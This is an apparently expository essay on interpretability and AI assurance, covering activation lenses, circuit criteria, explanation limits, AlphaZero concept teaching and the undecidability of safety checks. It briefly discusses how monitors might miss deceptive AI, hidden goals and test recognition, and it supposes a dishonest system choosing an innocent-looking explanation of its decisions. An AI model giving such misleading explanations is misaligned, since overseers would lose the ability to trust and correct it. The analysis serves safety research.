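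This error can be low even if the text is false or unreadable, so in principle the two copies could settle on a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues keep the text readable by first training both copies on ordinary summaries and then penalising the writer for drifting too far, but the text still contains invented details. In one test, the model had to finish a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The text for the end of that line correctly indicated that the model planned to use "rabbit" as the rhyme, but it also mentioned a white jacket, which appeared nowhere in the prompt.

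To check the rabbit claim, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the text, along with related words, rebuilt an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The model then switched to the new rhyme about half the time. Invented details are harder to screen out. Deleting a true claim from a text damages the reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one, but the difference is too noisy to show whether an individual claim is true. Claims that recur at neighbouring words are more likely to be true. Both findings concern claims about the prompt, which anyone can check, but claims about the model's reasoning can't be checked in the same way.

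The method has still led to at least one useful discovery. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The texts suggested that the model was representing the user as a native Russian speaker, in one prompt even before it reached the word "vodka". The model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", which is consistent with this explanation. The researchers then found training examples in which somebody had translated the questions into English but left the answers in the original language.

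The autoencoder also takes more compute than the lens. The lens needs one matrix multiplication per layer, whereas the autoencoder writes hundreds of words or word parts for every activation. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), this makes it impractical to run on every word of a long transcript.

### A worked example

When Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", it answered 8. The obvious explanation is that the model first identifies the animal as a spider and then retrieves the number of legs a spider has. The lens results support this, since "spider" ranks highly in the middle layers even though the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer.

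To test the proposal, they swapped spider for ant in the model's activations. Suppose the directions for the two words are perpendicular, and an activation contains 3 units of spider and 0.2 units of ant. The swap changes it to 0.2 units of spider and 3 units of ant, and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. If later layers use the animal represented there to determine the number of legs, the answer should become 6, and it did.

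This confirms one step in the route, but a full circuit has to meet further conditions. Imagine a much simpler network with four parts:

- A turns "spins webs" into *spider*.
- B turns *spider* and "legs" into 8.
- C is a memorised shortcut from "webs" and "legs" straight to 8.
- D registers that the prompt is in English, which has no effect on the answer.

A circuit is **faithful** if it produces the network's output when run alone. It is **complete** if removing any of its parts has the same effect on the circuit as on the whole network. It is **minimal** if every part affects the output, at least once some of the others are removed. Kevin Wang and colleagues set out criteria of this kind in 2022 for a circuit in GPT-2.

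| Proposed circuit | Faithful | Complete | Minimal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, B | yes | no, because the network without A and B still outputs 8 through C | yes |
| A, B, C, D | yes | yes | no, because D never matters |
| A, B, C | yes | yes | yes |

Someone who found A and B, and checked only that they produce 8 on their own, would have found a real mechanism but would be wrong about what happens if it fails. Completeness is also the hardest condition to check, because a circuit of 200 neurons has about $10^{60}$ subsets. In practice, researchers test a few removals and hope that the rest behave similarly.

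Claude's change from 8 to 6 is evidence that a shortcut like C was not deciding the answer to this prompt, since a strong shortcut would have kept it at 8. On 50 such two-step questions, though, the swap produced the predicted answer in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 and 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5. When the swap failed, the model may have taken another route, or the lens's direction for the word may have poorly matched the model's representation of the concept.

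The successes might also have a less interesting explanation. The direction for "spider" might contain a little of the direction for "8", so that swapping the animals also swaps the answers. If so, swapping the animals and swapping the answers directly should take effect at the same depth. On Sonnet 4.5, the animal-type swap took effect about 17% earlier, which suggests that the model uses the intermediate concept before it has computed the answer.

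### What the lens reaches and what it misses

Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of activations that can be built from a small number of lens directions. They compare it to the global workspace proposed in neuroscience, through which the brain makes a small selection of its information available to many processes at once. About 25 lens directions are meaningfully active at a time in the middle layers, and together they account for less than a tenth of the variation in the activations.

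The model seems to rely heavily on this small part to answer multi-step questions. The researchers built a separate representation of each intermediate concept without using the lens, then divided it into the part inside the J-space and the rest. On 90 two-step questions, swapping the inside part changed the answer as predicted in 61% of trials. Swapping the rest, which carried most of the variation, did so in 28%. When they also held the J-space at its original values, the 28% fell to 6%, so most of the remaining effect had passed through the J-space. This comes close to a completeness test, because the researchers looked for an effect that bypassed the J-space and found little.

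The explanation applies to these questions, but not to everything the model does. In another experiment, researchers swapped Spanish for French in the J-space while the model read a Spanish passage. The model then changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. It must have also represented the language somewhere else and used that representation to write.

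A test with line lengths gave a similar result. When the model only had to continue a text with fixed-width lines, it broke the lines in about the right place, but no number appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked for the number of characters, numbers appeared, and replacing numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed the answer from 46 to 65. Removing the ten strongest lens directions at each position, across many layers, reduced accuracy on two-step questions to close to zero but had almost no effect on simple classification and multiple-choice tests.

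In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues see a parallel with people, who can also misdescribe their own mental processes. They recall earlier work in which a language model's account of how it added two numbers had little to do with how it got the result. Dehaene and Naccache helped develop the workspace theory and are enthusiastic about the comparison with brains, though they think the evidence for a sudden, all-or-none entry into the workspace is still incomplete. The swaps would be just as informative if that comparison turned out to be wrong.

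The lens has other limits, most of which Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge. It can name only concepts that correspond to a single entry in the model's vocabulary, so "prompt injection" (hostile instructions hidden in material that a model reads) comes out as two separate words. It also doesn't show how concepts are related. For example, it can list "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing that the spider has eight legs. Some lists make no sense to anyone, and it's unclear whether the first third of the network contains nothing of this kind or the lens fails to detect it. Gurnee and colleagues also can't yet explain how a concept gets into the J-space.

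Anthropic asked Neel Nanda to review the work. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), he finds the evidence for some kind of working memory in these models overwhelming. He and two colleagues tried the lens on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from Alibaba. The experiments on intermediate concepts in a different language worked, but those on poetry and arithmetic did not, which he thinks could be due to experimenter error or a weaker model. On two-step questions, swapping the answer directly always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. Nanda suspects that his questions were too easy because they used pairs like France and Paris, which are already closely related in the model. The depth test ruled out that kind of association as the explanation for Sonnet 4.5, but it may apply to Qwen, so the spider result may not carry over to every model that answers "8".

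He also distinguishes variables from the algorithm that computes them. The lens finds variables, such as *spider* in the worked example, but reveals little about the algorithm. Nobody has yet said which parts of Claude turn "spins webs" into *spider*.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even a complete search can find more than one explanation that fits a network. In 2025, Maxime Méloux and colleagues studied networks that computed simple logical functions and were small enough for them to list every candidate explanation. Several different circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. When they instead started from an algorithm and looked for it in the network, more than one algorithm fitted. In statistical terms, the explanation was not identifiable, meaning that the evidence did not fix it uniquely.

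A network with four neurons is enough to see how this happens. It receives two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer yes if exactly one of them is 1. The neurons are

$$a = \max(0,\,x_1+x_2), \quad b = \max(0,\,x_1+x_2-1), \quad c = \max(0,\,x_1-x_2), \quad d = \max(0,\,x_2-x_1)$$

and the network answers yes if $\tfrac12(a-2b) + \tfrac12(c+d)$ is more than ¼.

| Inputs | $\tfrac12(a-2b)$ | $\tfrac12(c+d)$ | Answer |
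| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 0, 1 | ½ | ½ | yes |
| 1, 0 | ½ | ½ | yes |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | no |

The pairs $a, b$ and $c, d$ each give the right answer on their own, so both circuits are faithful. A researcher who found $a, b$ would say that the network counts the ones and cancels the result if there are two, while one who found $c, d$ would say that it detects a difference between the inputs. A completeness test shows that neither circuit is complete, because removing either pair leaves the answers unchanged.

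It can't determine what the neurons mean, though. One person could read $a$ as "at least one input is 1" and $b$ as "both inputs are 1". Another could read $a$ as the sum of two binary digits and $b$ as the carry, so that $a - 2b$ is the last digit of the sum. Both readings fit every possible input.

How much it matters that several explanations fit the same network depends on what they are for. If two explanations make the same predictions for every input and every change anyone might make to the network, choosing between them may be a matter of taste. If their predictions match only on the inputs that researchers tested, one of them will eventually be wrong. Méloux and colleagues leave open whether people should demand a unique explanation or settle for one that lets them predict and control the network.

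### From mechanisms to assurance

Suppose a developer wants to use this kind of research to show that a model will not do something harmful. The argument would need four premises:

1. Researchers have found mechanisms that are relevant to the harm.
2. They have described those mechanisms correctly.
3. They have missed none that matters.
4. Their description holds on inputs that they have not tried.

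Sharkey and colleagues set a similarly high standard. They count a network as understood if people can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal with it.

Current work suggests that researchers can find relevant mechanisms, at least when they know which behaviour they are interested in, and sometimes even when they don't. In one test, Opus 4.5 received fabricated search results and left them out of its answer without comment. While the model was reading the results, the lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud". Nanda writes that he would not have thought of this explanation.

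The evidence that descriptions are correct is more uneven. A swap that changes the output from 8 to 6 is a strong test, because a wrong description would probably have led to a different prediction. A fluent paragraph or a high score for a feature's label is much weaker evidence, given the invented white jacket and the random networks.

The evidence for generalising to new inputs is also mixed. If the direction for France stands for France wherever the model uses it, then swapping it for another country's should change the capital, the language and the continent together. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with countries, months, animals and number words. The predicted answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the swap was twice as strong. Countries did best and number words worst. These results are far better than chance, but not reliable enough for a developer to base a guarantee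 on them.

No current work supports the claim that researchers have found everything that matters in a large model. The Spanish experiment is direct evidence that one of the best available methods misses some computations. Gurnee and colleagues warn that training could make a harmful behaviour automatic, so that it bypasses the J-space in the same way. Some proofs built on mechanistic explanations do account for everything in a network, but so far only for very small networks.

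Some uses of interpretability do not need all four premises. Researchers can find a fault by identifying one bad mechanism and describing it correctly, and the Russian answers show that this already works on large models. Finding no fault is much less informative, because the researchers may have looked in the wrong place. The same applies when they search for hidden goals or for internal signs that a model recognises a test.

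### Three positions

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was optimistic in his April 2025 essay "The Urgency of Interpretability". He hoped for something like an MRI scan for AI that would reveal tendencies to lie or seek power before a model's release. He described a race between interpretability and the growing power of the models, and set his company the goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027. This goal is weaker than catching every problem that matters, but reliable detection still requires some idea of how much a search misses. Anthropic's researchers were more guarded in July 2026, when Gurnee and colleagues recommended the lens for monitoring but said they were not comfortable claiming that it is sufficient.

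Nanda argued in May 2025 that interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI. He does not think other methods will either, and he wants interpretability to be one of several layers of defence. In December 2025, his team at Google DeepMind described moving from trying to reverse engineer whole networks to working on practical problems where it could measure progress. Nanda expects the lens to suggest hypotheses that auditors would not have thought of, but also to produce many false alarms and miss important things. He adds that "basically no existing interpretability technique" would flag everything important.

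Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and the writer Laura Hiscott went further in the May 2025 essay "The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability", arguing that the bottom-up approach is a mistake. They say large networks are complex systems, like the weather or a living body, and people don't forecast the weather by following molecules. They think it may be impossible to compress such a network into an explanation short enough for a person to grasp, and that years of effort have produced little that anyone can use. They would rather work from the top down, by studying patterns across many neurons that correspond to high-level concepts and using those patterns to monitor and control the model.

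The 2026 results partly support Hendrycks and Hiscott. The J-lens reads a whole layer at once instead of building up from neurons, and it picks out directions by their effect on the model's output, which is close to what they recommend. But top-down methods have the same trouble providing assurance, since a pattern that tracks deception in every known case may be absent in a new one. Arora and colleagues also found circuits of about 200 neurons for verb agreement, which counts against the claim that bottom-up work can produce nothing useful. That evidence concerns only one grammatical rule, though, and Hendrycks and Hiscott could reply that nobody doubted a network would have a few simple parts.

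## Explanations that people may be unable to follow

Hendrycks and Hiscott suspect that nobody can compress a large network into an explanation short enough for a person to grasp. Yampolskiy had turned a similar suspicion into two general claims in 2019:

- **Unexplainability**: for certain decisions of an intelligent system, nobody can provide an explanation that is both 100% accurate and comprehensible.
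- **Incomprehensibility**: for certain decisions of an intelligent system, no human can completely understand any 100% accurate explanation.

Unexplainability and incomprehensibility are the same claim if "comprehensible" means that at least one human can completely understand the explanation, but Yampolskiy argues for them differently. His argument for unexplainability is based on what an explanation loses when somebody shortens it, and his argument for incomprehensibility is based on the limits of the person who receives it.

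Both definitions cover only "certain decisions", and Yampolskiy accepts that people can fully understand a program that plays tic-tac-toe. But in his conclusion he writes that no non-trivial explanation can be both accurate and understandable. One of his own examples counts against this broader claim, so only the narrower ones are worth testing. A chess program could explain why it gave up its queen by showing that the sacrifice forces checkmate in 12 moves. That explanation is not trivial, and a strong player could follow it.

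### What short explanations leave out

Yampolskiy's main argument for unexplainability uses a neural network that approves or refuses mortgages on the basis of a hundred facts about the applicant:

1. All hundred facts contribute to the decision.
2. An explanation that includes every fact and every weight is accurate but not useful.
3. An explanation that includes only the one or two most important facts is useful but inaccurate, because the decision could have been different if the network had considered only those.
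4. So no explanation is both accurate and useful.

Step 3 is true of only some applicants. Suppose a much simpler lender adds up points and approves anyone whose total is above zero. An applicant's debt can subtract up to 40 points, and each of the other 99 facts adds or subtracts at most 0.3.

Anna's debt lowers her score by 40 points. The other 99 facts could add at most 29.7 points, so the lender would refuse her whatever they were. "Your debt is too high" omits those 99 facts and is still a completely accurate answer to why the lender refused her.

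Ben's debt does not lower his total. Of his other facts, 49 add 0.3 each and 50 subtract 0.3 each, so his total is −0.3. If any one of those 50 had added 0.3 instead, he would have got the loan, so no list of one or two facts explains his refusal. A real network combines facts in more complicated ways, which makes it harder to tell whether an applicant is like Anna or like Ben. The argument still works only for people like Ben.

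Yampolskiy also compares explanation to lossless compression, which shortens a file without losing information. A useful explanation has to be simpler than the whole model but keep everything relevant to the decision. However, no lossless method can shorten every file. For example, there are eight strings of three binary digits but only seven shorter strings (counting the empty one), so no method can give each of the eight its own shorter code. He concludes that some decisions have no explanation simpler than the model itself.

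The counting is right, but it doesn't show which decisions these are. Suppose 20 switches control a lamp, giving 1,048,576 possible settings. If the lamp is on exactly when an odd number of switches are up, one sentence describes its behavior for every setting. If a coin toss decided whether the lamp is on for each setting, there is almost certainly no description much shorter than the full list. A trained network is presumably somewhere in between. An explanation of one decision also doesn't have to reproduce the whole model.

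A system could also restrict itself to decisions that it can explain. Yampolskiy rejects this because those decisions may be worse. This is a real drawback, but people might accept it in exchange for explanations.

Yampolskiy's last argument treats decisions as mathematical conjectures and explanations as proofs. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic cannot prove some true statements, so some decisions would have no explanation. Yampolskiy concedes that this mapping may not preserve what the decisions are about.

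I think there is a more basic problem, which is that "explanation" has changed its meaning.

An explanation in the mortgage argument describes how the decision came about, whereas an explanation here proves that the decision was right. Any decision a program makes comes from a finite run, and a full record of that run proves that the program made it, so only the decision's correctness might lack a proof. The forced checkmate, for example, proves that the queen sacrifice is good without showing how the program found it.

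### Checking a proof and understanding it

The argument for incomprehensibility also depends on treating explanations as proofs:

1. An ideal explanation of a decision proves that the decision is correct.
2. Such proofs can be arbitrarily long and complex.
3. Human memory, attention and intelligence are limited.
4. So there are decisions whose explanations no human can understand.

The second and third premises are hard to deny, but the first conflates checking with understanding. A student can check every line of a proof and still not see why the theorem is true, and simple software can check formal proofs without understanding anything. Conversely, a chess player can understand that a sacrifice works because the enemy king has no way out, without having checked every reply. A limit on what people can check therefore does not necessarily limit what they can understand.

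Yampolskiy's evidence about human limits is uneven. He notes that short-term memory holds about seven items, which is a real constraint on thinking without paper. He also predicts that people will be unable to understand any concept that requires an IQ above 250, since nobody has ever scored that high. But IQ compares people with one another, and on the usual scale 250 is ten standard deviations above the average. A score that high would be absent from any human population, however clever its members were, so its absence doesn't show how difficult a concept must be before nobody can grasp it.

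Yampolskiy later co-wrote *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021), which lists both claims as not proven. Brcic and Yampolskiy object that the original argument leaves understanding "vaguely defined as proof-checking" and never defines how to measure accuracy. They do list as proven a narrower result by Arthur Charlesworth, who defines comprehending a system as being able to produce correct proofs about it, and shows that a system cannot fully comprehend itself in this sense.

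### Does an explanation have to be fully accurate?

Physicists explain why the pressure in a car tyre rises on a hot day by treating air molecules as points that don't attract one another. Real molecules have a size and do attract one another, but the resulting law,

$$PV = nRT,$$

is accurate to within 1% for air at ordinary pressures. (Here $P$ is pressure, $V$ volume, $n$ the amount of gas, $T$ temperature and $R$ a constant.) A record of every molecule's path would be more accurate and a worse explanation, because nobody could tell from it that the pressure would have risen just the same if the molecules had started somewhere else.

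At several hundred atmospheres, the size of the molecules matters and the simple gas law fails. An idealised explanation is good when the things it leaves out make no difference to the question, and it is safe to use when people know where that stops being true. Physicists know this for gases, but interpretability researchers often don't know it for networks. "Leela plays the winning line once it has found it" is a reasonable idealisation, but Sandmann and colleagues collected thousands of positions where it fails.

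Yampolskiy could reply that safety is different, because a detail that an explanation omits may be the dangerous one. This is a good reason to demand more detail when the stakes are high, but it doesn't justify requiring 100% accuracy of every explanation, a standard that would leave most of physics unexplained too.

### Length, missing concepts and limited minds

Like a system itself, an accurate explanation may be too long to read or use concepts that people lack. It may also require them to hold too many things in mind at once. Abstraction, teaching and tools help with these to different degrees:

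| Obstacle | Abstraction | Teaching | Tools |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length | Helps if one rule covers many cases | Helps little | Can search and check the parts |
| Missing concepts | Helps only once somebody has the right concept | Helps most | Can find good examples |
| Memory and reasoning | Turns many items into one | Makes the grouping automatic with practice | Can store and calculate, but not understand on a person's behalf |

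A full proof of the checkmate in 12 moves contains 177,147 lines of play if Black has three possible replies to each of White's first eleven moves. A computer can check every line, but a person may not need to if a single observation covers them all, such as that a white knight guards the black king's only escape square. Someone who has never noticed how a knight can do this would need to learn it first.

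None of these remedies would help with the lamp whose settings somebody chose by tossing coins. A computer can look up any setting, but there is no rule to abstract or concept to teach. Decisions like these are the best candidates for what Yampolskiy had in mind. How many of them a capable system makes is an empirical question.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

The best test of teaching so far is the experiment in which four grandmasters studied AlphaZero's concepts. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, define a concept as a unit of knowledge that helps someone solve a task, and assume that AlphaZero represents it as a direction $v$ in one layer's activations. Write $z_t^+$ for the activations after $t$ moves of the continuation that AlphaZero's search prefers and $z_t^-$ for those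 after $t$ moves of a worse one. The method finds

$$\min_v \lVert v\rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v\cdot z_t^+ \ge v\cdot z_t^- \ \text{ for every } t \le T$$

The concept should be at least as present at every step of the better plan as in the worse one, and minimising $\lVert v\rVert_1$, the total size of the entries in $v$, removes whatever is irrelevant. As written, the inequality allows $v$ to be all zeros, so it has to require some positive gap. If a good plan avoids the concept, the inequality is reversed.

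Most directions found this way are either familiar to chess players or useful in only one position. To find less familiar ones, the researchers used positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move. They then applied two filters.

The teachability filter needed a student model that could play chess but had not learned the concept. The researchers used an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version in fewer than a fifth of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of these positions, tested it on others, and compared the result with training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The filter eliminated 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

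For the novelty filter, the researchers tried to rebuild each $v$ twice, once from directions typical of AlphaZero's games and once from the same number of directions typical of human games. They kept $v$ only if AlphaZero's directions gave a smaller error for every number of directions they tried. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates would survive both filters.

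The four grandmasters were all current or former world champions. Each first solved puzzles illustrating three or four of the concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody gave them a name or description for any concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

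| Grandmaster | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, they went from 25% correct to 47%. Performance improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened Black's king, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. Several moves later, AlphaZero could trade its queen for a bishop and a knight, which works only because of that weakness. On this concept, the grandmaster went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four.

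Schut and colleagues call their study a proof of concept, which seems right. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. But if each concept counts as one observation, their breakdown implies a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain would still be unlikely to be due to chance, but it is much less certain than they report.

The cause of the gain is also uncertain. The new puzzles may have been easier, or the players may have learned to look for strange moves. The researchers think such experienced players are less susceptible to this, but can't rule it out. The grandmasters, unlike the student network, had no comparison with random positions. A second group that studied random AlphaZero positions would have helped to separate the possible explanations.

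Even if the players did learn the concepts, it is unclear how well anyone can explain them. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the exact connection between two puzzles for the same concept may not be obvious to people. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people can learn a machine's skill from examples than that they can understand the reasons for its moves.

### Do capable systems share people's concepts?

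Missing concepts would be a smaller problem if capable systems tended to arrive at the concepts people already use. The natural abstraction hypothesis, developed by the researcher John Wentworth, predicts that they will. A container of gas has an enormous number of molecules, but only a few summaries of them, such as temperature and pressure, matter for almost anything happening elsewhere. If most of the world is like this, many different minds should find the same summaries useful.

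In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which is easier to test. They argued that as neural networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some networks learn from images and others from text.

One measure of this compares which inputs two models treat as similar. One model receives $n$ pictures and the other receives their captions. The score is the share of each item's $k$ nearest neighbours that the two models have in common, averaged over all items. Unrelated models would score $k/(n-1)$ on average, or 1% for ten neighbours among 1,001 items. Global measures instead compare the whole pattern of similarities.

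*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that larger models can look more alike by chance. Wider layers raise global similarity scores even for unrelated models. Researchers also tend to compare every pair of layers and report the best match, which gives two 12-layer models 144 chances to match and two 48-layer models 2,304. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the data so that captions no longer matched their pictures, repeated the whole procedure and counted only similarity above the shuffled result. The global trend largely disappeared. Models still matched in which items were neighbours, but not in how far apart the items were.

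The correction itself may have removed a real trend. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *From Plato to Aristotle* that correcting the best match over all layers can turn a rising trend into a falling one, as it did for the LLaMA-1 family of language models. When they compared models at a fixed depth instead, the correction did not change the trend's direction. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

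Other researchers disagree about what the similarity means. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes the evidence for convergence as overwhelming, even between models and the human brain, but finds no consensus on what they are converging to. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters represent their inputs similarly but reason about them differently. Their representations were most similar on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. Untrained models with random weights resembled one another more than trained ones did, so some of the similarity must come from the models' shared design. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues on philosophical grounds that even real convergence would not establish that the models represent one underlying reality, because they may share spurious correlations.

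Most of this evidence compares models with other models, and models that learn from human writing could inherit human concepts from it. AlphaZero is a better test of independent discovery because it was trained without human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* showed in 2022 that researchers could still recover many human chess concepts from its network. Schut and colleagues also found links between one of their new concepts and familiar ones, such as gaining space. They observe that AlphaZero's ideas often combine known concepts in ways that break the usual human principles. Some concepts that seem alien may therefore be new combinations of familiar ones, which should make them easier to teach.

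Chess has simple, fixed rules, so it's unclear how far this extends to more general systems. Even complete agreement on concepts would remove only one of the three obstacles, since an explanation in familiar terms can still be far too long.

### What a partial explanation is worth

Anna, whom the lender refused because of her debt, wants to know what she could change. She needs to know only that her debt is too high and how far it has to fall. A regulator who suspects that the lender discriminates against certain neighbourhoods also needs to know the minor facts and to compare many applicants. The bank's managers, who must decide whether to keep using the system after a sudden rise in interest rates, need an explanation that still holds for applicants unlike the earlier ones.

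Brcic and Yampolskiy point out that, without a full record of the computation, several simpler explanations will usually fit the same decision, and the person checking cannot tell them apart without further assumptions. A dishonest system that chooses its own explanation could pick the one that looks most innocent. They only sketch a proof, and suggest that the bigger the gap between the explanation and the real process, the more harmful decisions a system could justify.

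The checker can narrow that gap by testing explanations on other cases. If the lender tells Ben it refused him because of his debt, he can submit the same application with a lower debt and see whether the answer changes. That may be enough for a loan, because a mistake affects one person and the lender can correct it later. Someone deciding whether to give a system control of a power grid can't rely on later correction in the same way, and needs good evidence that nothing missing from the explanation could cause serious harm. This requires less than 100% accuracy, but it is much closer to Yampolskiy's standard than anything Anna needs.

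## Mathematical limits on verifying any program

Someone deciding whether an AI system should run a power grid could do without an explanation of it if they had a proof that it never does anything dangerous. A universal checker would be even better, but none can exist. Such a checker would be sound and complete, meaning that it could read any program and answer correctly, in a finite time, whether that program could ever do something forbidden. The reason this is impossible goes back to a result Alan Turing proved in 1936.

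### From halting to safety

Turing asked whether a program, run on a particular input, will eventually stop, a question now called the halting problem. Running the program answers the question only if it stops, because a program still running after a year might stop the next day.

Suppose a program H could always determine correctly whether a given program stops on a given input. Somebody could then write a program D that reads the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program stops when its input is its own text. D loops forever if H outputs "stops", and stops if H outputs "never stops". When D runs on its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what H predicts, so H is wrong. The halting problem is therefore undecidable, meaning that no single algorithm solves it correctly in every case.

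Safety is undecidable for the same reason. Take any program M and any input w, and write a new program S:

1. Run M on w, with no connection to the outside world.
2. If M stops, cut the power to the whole grid.

Step 1 is harmless, so S is dangerous exactly when M stops on w. Anyone with a checker that decided safety for all programs could solve the halting problem by building S for each M and w and checking whether S is safe. No algorithm can solve the halting problem, so no such checker exists.

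It is easy to write an S that nobody knows to be safe or unsafe. Suppose M checks the even numbers above 2 in order and stops if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, is that no such number exists. Mathematicians have checked it up to about 4 × 10¹⁸ but have not proved it. This S fits on one page and a student could explain every line, so it is as interpretable as a program can be, but nobody knows for certain that it will never cut the power.

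### Rice's theorem

The same argument would work for a program that sends an email or prints a swear word. In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice proved the general version, now called Rice's theorem, that every non-trivial semantic property of programs is undecidable. A property is semantic if it depends only on what a program computes, not on how it is written, and non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't.

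The proof uses a program, Silent, that never outputs anything. Suppose Silent has the property in question, as it does for most safety requirements, because it never does anything forbidden. Let Q be a program that lacks the property. For any M and w, we can build a program that runs M on w, discards the result, and then behaves like Q. If M stops on w, the new program computes exactly what Q does, so it lacks the property. If M never stops, the new program computes the same thing as Silent, so it has the property. Deciding the property would therefore again solve the halting problem. If Silent lacks the property, the same construction works with a Q that has it.

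Rice's theorem does not apply to properties of a program's text. A checker can easily decide whether a program has fewer than 100 lines or contains an instruction to send data over a network. Such facts sometimes settle a semantic question too, because a program with no way to send data will never send any. But Rice's theorem rules out a textual test that answers a nontrivial semantic question correctly for every program.

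### From all programs to superintelligence

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) used a program like S in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* to argue that nobody can guarantee the containment of a superintelligence, a system far more capable than the best human minds. Their container is an algorithm that predicts whether a program will harm people in the current state of the world, and runs the program only if it predicts no harm. Whether a program will cause harm is undecidable for arbitrary programs. To apply this result to a superintelligence, they assume that it can run any program, receive any input and take harmful actions.

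These assumptions are too weak for the conclusion. Imagine a system that has access to the grid's controls but never uses them. It only runs whatever program people give it, in isolation, and prints "finished" if the program stops. This system can run any program, yet it harms nobody on any input. Whether a system will do harm is undecidable only if the harm depends on how an arbitrary calculation turns out, and being able to run any program doesn't make a system behave that way. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026) makes a similar leap from the theorems of Turing and Gödel to the claim that sufficiently powerful AI models will behave unpredictably.

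Alfonseca and colleagues make more modest claims about practice. They think a real container's error rate could be very small but never zero. They point out that people run billions of programs without any guarantee, including phone apps that nobody has proved incapable of starting a nuclear war. They reasonably doubt that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, but that doubt comes from the system's capability, not from computability theory.

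Yampolskiy's unverifiability has a different source, which is that every checker might be mistaken. Each checker therefore needs another to check it, and so on, so confidence can approach certainty but never reach it. A checker that verifies itself doesn't solve the problem, because an error in it could make it report that it has none. The chain typically ends with a single human, whose brain nobody knows how to verify.

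This regress also applies to long division. If three independent checkers each miss one error in ten, all three together miss one in a thousand, and adding checkers can reduce that further. In practice, this depends on the checkers being independent, since three copies of one AI model would probably miss the same errors. Turing's result is more specific, because it applies even to a checker that never miscalculates.

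### Why finiteness does not settle it

Turing's proof assumes that programs have unlimited memory, which real computers lack. A machine with $n$ bits of memory has at most $2^n$ states. If it runs for more than $2^n$ steps without outside input, it must have repeated a state and will loop forever. Its halting problem is therefore decidable in principle. But even 300 bits, about enough to store a short book title, allow 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

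Many neural networks are simpler than general programs, because they do a fixed amount of arithmetic and then stop, but they are still hard to check. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues studied ReLU networks, whose neurons replace negative sums with zero, and specifications that consist of linear inequalities. They proved that determining whether any allowed input violates the specification is NP-complete. Someone who has a violating input can confirm it quickly by running the network. However, a fast method for determining whether one exists would also give a fast method for thousands of scheduling, packing and logic problems, and nobody has found such a method in half a century of trying.

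The problem is hard because a network can contain a logic puzzle. Suppose a host is choosing among three guests, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are each 1 if that guest comes and 0 otherwise. At least one of $a$ and $b$ must come, $a$ won't come without $c$, and $b$ and $c$ refuse to meet. The network

$$y = 3 - \max(0,\,1-a-b) - \max(0,\,a-c) - \max(0,\,b+c-1)$$

loses one point for every broken condition. Let the specification be that $y$ always stays below 3. An input violates it exactly when it is a guest list that satisfies everybody, such as $a$ and $c$ without $b$. A verifier that decides whether this network meets its specification has therefore decided whether the puzzle has a solution.

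This example has only eight possible guest lists, but 300 guests would give 2 × 10⁹⁰. Such puzzles are NP-complete once conditions can involve three guests at a time. Allowing inputs between 0 and 1 doesn't remove the difficulty, because a designer can subtract a penalty of $a - \max(0,\,2a-1)$ for each guest, which is zero only at 0 and 1. Most computer scientists believe that no method is fast on all these puzzles, a conjecture called P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it.

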